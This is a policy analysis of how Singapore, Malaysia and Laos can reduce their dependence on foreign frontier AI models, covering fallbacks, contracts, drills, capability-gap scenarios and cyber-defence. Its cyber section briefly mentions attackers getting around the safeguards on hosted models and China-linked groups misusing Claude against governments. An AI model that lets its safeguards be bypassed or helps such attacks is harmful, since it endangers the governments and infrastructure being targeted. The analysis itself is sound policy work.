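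Agencies can avoid paying for idle backup machines by using them for ordinary work. If a foreign provider suspended access, the government servers that already run open-source models on Singapore's sensitive data could drop less urgent jobs, such as summarising old reports overnight, and run the chatbots that answer the public's questions. This lowers the cost of a reserve from $7 million a year to an amount a finance ministry would approve.

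Agencies also have to maintain the fallback model. One that was nearly as good as the best model in January may be well behind by the following January, so engineers should replace it once or twice a year and repeat the tests. Many of the strongest candidates are Chinese, which raises doubts about hidden flaws and censorship. No fallback of this kind would have replaced Mythos 5 for the organisations that used it to find security flaws. For that work, governments have to rely on older hosted models and skilled people.

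### What a contract can do

Contracts did not keep Anthropic's models running for its customers in June. A company has to obey its own government, and most suppliers' terms excuse them when the law prevents them from providing the service. A clause promising uninterrupted service therefore offers little protection against a cut-off required by law, which is the kind governments fear most.

Contracts help with decisions the provider makes itself. A ministry could ask for six months' notice before the provider retires a model, a fixed price for the length of the agreement, and a warning before any change in filters or in how long the provider keeps data. It could also ask to stay on the version it has tested until its engineers approve the next one.

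Exit terms matter as much, because an agency that leaves a supplier needs its documents, its bots' instructions, its logs and its test results in a form that another system can read. Without them it would have to rebuild everything, which gives the supplier a great deal of power over the price at renewal.

A few contract clauses would help even if a foreign government ordered the cutoff. The provider could promise to notify the ministry as soon as the law allows, refund fees for the days without service, and automatically move the ministry to its best remaining model, which in June would have been Opus 4.8. The refund wouldn't cover the lost work, but prompt notice would matter. A peer in the Lords debate said the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. An official told at once could still have warned agencies before Monday.

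Small countries may struggle to get such terms, since a company with hundreds of millions of users has little reason to rewrite its contract for a country as small as Bhutan. A standard contract for all of ASEAN would be most useful to its smaller members.

### Drills

A fallback that nobody has used will probably fail the first time. Passwords may have expired, the only engineer who knew how to switch systems may have changed jobs, or an office may have connected its payment system directly to the provider's website. Agencies can find these problems by deliberately switching off the main model.

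An agency could begin with an announced one-hour drill in one department, then move to longer drills without warning. It should measure how long the switch took, how many replies were wrong, and which jobs nobody could finish. The unfinished jobs are the most useful result, because they show where AI has become essential without anyone noticing.

Drills take little time compared with the hours a working fallback could save. Pair's builders estimate that it saves officers about 9,000 hours for every working hour it runs. If every officer spent two hours each quarter using a fallback that kept 80% of that value, the public service would lose about 14,000 hours a year. In the example above, a fallback that worked at once would save 17 times as many hours in a single suspension.

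These drills test machines, so staff need a different exercise. An officer who has always used a bot to answer grant questions may never have read the rules. Agencies could ask officers to answer perhaps one in twenty enquiries without AI and compare the results over time. If the Polish doctors' experience carries over to offices, agencies would see skills fading before an outage exposed the problem. GovTech has a particular reason to try this because more than 1,500 of its officers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help build and maintain the country's digital services.

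A drill cannot reproduce a crisis in which all customers switch providers at once. If all of Anthropic's customers turned to Google on the same morning, Google might have to ration its service, and a small ministry would not be served first. This is another reason for a government to keep some capacity at home for its most important services.

### What Singapore's agreement with Anthropic offers

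On 14 October 2026, three and a half months after the suspension ended, Singapore signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on AI safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Anthropic opened an office in Singapore the same day and will hold technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models.

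Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that the company's memorandum with Singapore does not give the country priority access to unreleased models. He said any organisation can apply to Anthropic's programme for verified cyber defenders (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*).

Other countries' experience suggests that such agreements do not prevent a cut-off. Australia signed one with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, which the Australian Government (2026) describes as a statement of "shared understanding and intent". Ten weeks later, Australians lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic announced a safety memorandum with South Korea on 17 June, when Koreans could not use the company's newest model. The order also made no exception for the company's investors or their countries, although GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had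 led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February.

Singapore still benefits from its memorandum. Its engineers will learn more about how the models fail, which should help them judge what the country buys better. The ministry will also know whom to call if an incident happens on a weekend. Sellitto said Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could.

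Only the American government could offer a real guarantee of access, and it has its own reasons to consider one. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the suspension damaged Washington's campaign to sell American AI abroad, since foreign buyers were already growing more frustrated with American technology and more interested in their own. A promise of 30 days' notice before any cut-off for hospitals and public services in friendly countries would be a small concession for the United States and would address much of that frustration. The promise could exclude models with dangerous hacking skills, which most public services don't need.

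## Does the strategy still work if the best models pull far ahead?

A fallback model is useful only while it is nearly as good as the model it replaces. Similarly, the strategy of using AI that others build works well only while governments can cheaply get models close to the best, and they may not always be able to.

### Four possible worlds

In October 2026 Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sorted the possibilities by how fast the best models improve and by the frontier premium, their lead over open and cheap models.

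| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

The researchers define Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. The positions of the other three worlds in the table are inferred from their names.

Chokepoint World would come about only if adding computing power keeps bringing large gains and the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. American developers would also have to protect their data and methods and learn to block distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's answers. The gap between American and Chinese systems would then grow quickly.

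Washington could ration the best models, and it would have more reason to do so as the models gained hacking and military skills. Allied governments might keep access for their own agencies, but the public would lose most of its access. The researchers see the June 2026 suspension as an early sign of such rationing.

The other three worlds would probably work as follows. In Adopt for Advantage, cheap models keep up with the best ones, and countries have years to learn how to use them. In Transform or Die, everyone gets powerful AI at about the same time, and countries that reorganise slowly lose business to faster ones. In Tiered Access, the best models stay well ahead but improve slowly, so suppliers can sort customers by price or political trust, and customers have time to bargain.

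Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the two variables affect each other and that the world may move from one scenario to another. They mainly advise middle powers to find a chokepoint in the supply chain, which they consider valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. They cite Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before it was clear how much chips would matter.

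### Singapore, Malaysia and Laos in each world

| World | Singapore | Malaysia | Laos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Does very well, with shared tools and trained staff | Has time to spread AI through its factories | Gains slowly, for lack of engineers |
| Transform or Die | Does well if it can retrain workers fast enough | Could lose factory and office work to faster rivals | Falls behind although the models are free |
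| Tiered Access | Can pay, and has close ties with Washington | Can offer data-centre sites in return for access | Uses older or Chinese models |
| Chokepoint World | Needs Washington's permission | Needs permission and has a weaker claim to it | Has little access, and few services that would use it |

Public services would suffer less than the economy if the gap grew, because a tax office has no competitors. A bank's customers can move to a foreign bank with a better model, and much of the work in the industries Singapore has chosen for AI, such as finance and logistics, faces competition from abroad. A large gap would therefore hurt Singapore's exporters long before it hurt its public services.

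Malaysia's factories face the same problem and have less money to solve it. The country also hosts both American and Chinese technology companies and has joined China's AI organisation. Its ties to China may count against it if Washington starts ranking customers by how much it trusts them.

Laos loses the least by not having the best models, since its shortage of engineers already limits how much AI it can use. Its greater risk is dependence on one supplier. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with Huawei's earlier telecoms business. Chinese companies give the weights away, then sell the products and services around them. A Lao ministry could replace the model fairly easily, but replacing the cloud, the software and the only contractor who understands them would be much harder.

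### How large is the gap now?

The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best hosted ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) calls this a "rubber-band dynamic" because open models keep closing the gap within months. It concludes that "for now" countries outside the United States and China can get good enough AI without building frontier models.

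Anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026. If it fits the four-month pattern, it trails the best hosted models but is about as capable as the best ones available in March. Most offices would find that more than adequate.

Running Kimi K3 takes a lot of hardware. Even if engineers compress each of its 2.8 trillion parameters to half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 0.64 terabytes of fast memory, so a ministry would need three such servers to load one copy. At $3 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $630,000 a year. That is a small expense for Singapore, whose public service might need a hundred servers anyway, but a large one for a Lao ministry with a few hundred staff. The ministry could pay a cloud company to run the model, but the company could then cut off its access.

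The frontier premium is therefore larger for some countries than for others. For a government that wants control, the relevant gap is between the best hosted model and the best model it can run itself. In the 2025 test of Burmese, the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was six points behind Google's best hosted model, but a version small enough to run on a single chip was twenty points behind.

The same lag in months leaves a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. Suppose the length of job that the best model can finish doubles every eight months. An open model four months behind could then finish jobs about 70% as long. If the length doubled every two months, the same lag would limit the open model to jobs a quarter as long. A government that tracked only the lag in months would miss this widening gap.

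Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the American lead gives Washington only a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, though it expects the great powers to remain dependent on outside resources and partners. The four-month lag between models has held steady so far.

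Two things that could widen the gap became more likely in 2026. The US government showed it was willing to hold back new models, and its November chip rule limits the computing power Chinese developers can rent abroad. Both could take many months to affect the quality of open models, so the index may be slow to show the effect. A developer can also stop publishing its weights.

For ordinary work, evidence from 2026 points to the Transform or Die scenario, in which AI progresses quickly and the gap between the best models and the rest is small. This scenario favours countries that adopt AI quickly, as Singapore is trying to do. Slower countries should worry more about it than about lacking a national model.

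### Which public services need the best model?

Most tasks do not need the best models, as Singapore's digital ministry told Parliament in July. ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank's network, goes further, saying that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the price. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits how officials use Pair, which is mostly for searching and rewriting.

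The quality of a bot's answer about a home-repair grant depends mainly on whether it finds the right rule, and a stronger model can't make up for a missing document. Wired-Gov likewise sees promise in narrow uses, such as automating farm work, raising productivity in shipbuilding and improving access to personalised healthcare. These need good local data and people who will change how they work.

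Having the best model matters more when a task has many steps. Suppose a strong model gets each step right 99% of the time and a weaker one 97%. An officer who asks each for a single paragraph would hardly notice the difference. But if an agent has to complete 50 steps in a row without correcting itself, the strong model finishes the job correctly about 61% of the time and the weaker one about 22%. A government that moves from chatbots to agents may therefore find that a model that worked well enough for chatbots is not good enough for agents.

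Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, and agencies can add checks, so the difference will usually be smaller than this. Breaking a long job into short ones that an official approves would reduce it further, though the agency would save less time.

The best model also matters when nobody can easily check the answer, as with a rare disease in a hospital that has no specialist. An agency can find out which of its services need the best model by testing the best hosted model against the best one it can run itself, on its own cases, twice a year. If the hosted model gets only one more answer in a hundred right, the agency should use the model it controls. If it gets fifteen more right, the agency needs to decide whether the service is worth depending on a model it doesn't control.

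### Cyber-defence

Defending computer systems is the hardest case for a country that relies on second-best models, because the quality of the attackers' AI matters as much as the quality of its own. Leicht argues that a country whose AI is weaker than its adversaries' has an unacceptable security deficit.

New AI models can improve very quickly at finding security flaws in software. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos helped find 271 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Earlier testing with a Claude Opus model had found 22, of which 14 were serious. Mythos was not necessarily twelve times better, because nobody has published how serious the 271 flaws were and the two tests may have differed in effort. But an average lag of four months across all skills could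 hide a much larger gap in finding security flaws.

Few countries could use Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, and Anthropic later offered it to the European Union. OpenAI gave its own cyber model to the European Commission and offered access to verified defenders. Anthropic widened its programme in June, shortly before the suspension.

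Leicht describes three ways attackers can get strong models. They can use open models close to the frontier, steal a model, or bypass the safeguards on a hosted one. The right defence depends on the method.

If criminals download an open model, a defender can download the same one. Leicht's security deficit then comes from a lack of staff and machines, which a government can fix without access to the frontier. It is much harder to fix if attackers misuse a hosted model that the defender's country cannot get. A milder form of this has already happened. In 2025, groups linked to China used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure, as Csernatoni and Pawlak describe in a Carnegie paper. The groups got access even though Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so a ban on foreign users might not have stopped them, but it would have kept the law-abiding ministries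 they attacked from using Claude.

A country without access to Mythos still benefits when others use it to find flaws in shared software. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a clinic in Laos gets the fix by updating its browser. Lack of access does the most damage to systems used only locally, such as the Lao health ministry's patient database or software that a local contractor wrote for a Malaysian water company, because nobody in Silicon Valley will look for flaws in them.

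Early access also helps little without enough people to make repairs. Suppose a national health service has 400 dangerous flaws, and in four months attackers will get a model that can find them. With early access, the service will still have 200 flaws when the attackers arrive if it repairs 50 a month, and none if it repairs 100 a month. Without early access, it will still have all 400, unless it has found and repaired some using its own staff or older tools.

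The 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide, according to Chatham House. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. AI makes such delays more dangerous because attackers can use it to study a fix, learn what was wrong with the old version, and attack everyone who has not updated.

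Chatham House argues that aligning with a great power doesn't solve the problem, because an ally may still lose access in a crisis. It published that warning on 3 June, nine days before Britain lost access to Fable 5 and failed to get an exemption. It recommends that middle powers instead coordinate by building on an existing network that includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. Members would share warnings and send rapid-response teams across borders, and Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency channels between governments.

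This would help Laos more than Singapore, since Laos lacks people to respond to an attack. But it would not give either country a tool like Mythos. A country with access could search its neighbours' systems for flaws on their behalf, but it would then know their weaknesses. Southeast Asian governments probably trust each other enough to share warnings about criminals, but not enough to reveal those weaknesses.

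### Leverage, joint effort or a choice of patron

Winter-Levy and colleagues, Brookings and Chatham House all accept that middle powers will keep depending on others, but they disagree about how to make that dependence safer.

The Carnegie researchers want a country to hold something that would make the United States reluctant to cut it off. Some form of mutual dependence would be enough, even without a supply-chain chokepoint. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that middle powers could create this dependence by hosting secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access, using so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive, or buying shares in the developers.

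Malaysia has the sites to try hosting data centres, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has already invested in Anthropic. That stake did not exempt Singapore from the June order, and a data centre in Johor would not have helped either, because the order covered foreigners wherever the servers were. Such ties may still make Washington hesitate before the next order, but they offer little protection once it has decided.

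In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra criticises proposals that Europe should give American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for data centres in exchange for access to their models. She argues that tying Europe's industry to American developers would lead to further capture. Her objection is strong where the host makes these concessions first and gets only a promise, but weaker where it gets something it can use straight away, such as a reserved share of a site's chips.

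Brookings opposes using supply positions as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Both camps rely on Washington knowing what it would lose, and they differ mainly on whether anyone should say so openly.

Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool large training runs, computing power and research, while each country keeps control of its own applications. The joint effort would concentrate on robots and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as what it costs. China is already too far ahead in cheap general-purpose robots, and its factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

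Governments would support the effort mainly by promising to buy the results. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, and 1% of that is €20 billion, twice the public money behind the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders and one company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had neither and never produced a rival to the American providers.

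Brookings estimates that the plan would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. The plan would also remain exposed to American export controls. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings would build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and its model for robots is not due until around 2030.

Southeast Asian countries could join this plan, though they are not at its centre. Brookings proposes giving countries access in proportion to what they contribute, including energy and data. Singapore could offer data from its port and hospitals, Malaysia could offer factories for testing, and Laos could offer hydropower.

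Chatham House recommends different routes for different countries. It suggests specialising for countries with an existing industrial strength, and aligning for those with serious security threats, few technical skills or close ties to one great power. Countries that trust each other and face common threats can share. Hedging suits those with enough expertise to run several suppliers' systems at once, such as Singapore. By these criteria, Malaysia could specialise in chip packaging while hedging, and Laos would probably end up aligned with China.

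Its advice on how to align is more useful to Laos than the choice itself. A junior partner should get the terms in writing, including when the other side may suspend access. It should also keep enough skilled people to judge the systems it receives and to be able to leave the partnership if the terms get worse.

| Advice | What it assumes | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie: find leverage | Washington would rather supply a country than lose what that country provides | A country with a chokepoint asks for access and Washington still refuses |
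| Brookings: build together | Governments will buy from each other even when a foreign product is cheaper | No binding orders by about 2028, when the first EU gigafactories are due |
| Chatham House: align | The great power keeps its promise for many years | It cuts off a close partner for months |
| Chatham House: hedge | Both great powers tolerate it | One of them makes countries choose |

The June suspension was a poor test of the first and third rows. Users in the Netherlands, which has the best chokepoint, and in the UAE, which has aligned most closely with Washington, lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else. But the suspension lasted only 18 days, and the Dutch government did not publicly threaten to withhold anything.

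Timing is a bigger weakness in the Carnegie advice. Leverage would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, where progress is fast, but a position like ASML's takes decades to build. A country that starts now would probably be too late, so the advice mainly helps countries that already have a strong position. For Malaysia or Singapore, that means keeping their chip plants modern and hard to replace, but Laos has nothing comparable to protect.

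Hedging may be tested first. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement. According to Brookings, the draft treats the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was China's AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover an independent alliance of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, Malaysia would find it harder to join the American initiative without leaving the Chinese one, and Singapore would have to ask Washington whether it could join a Brookings-style coalition.
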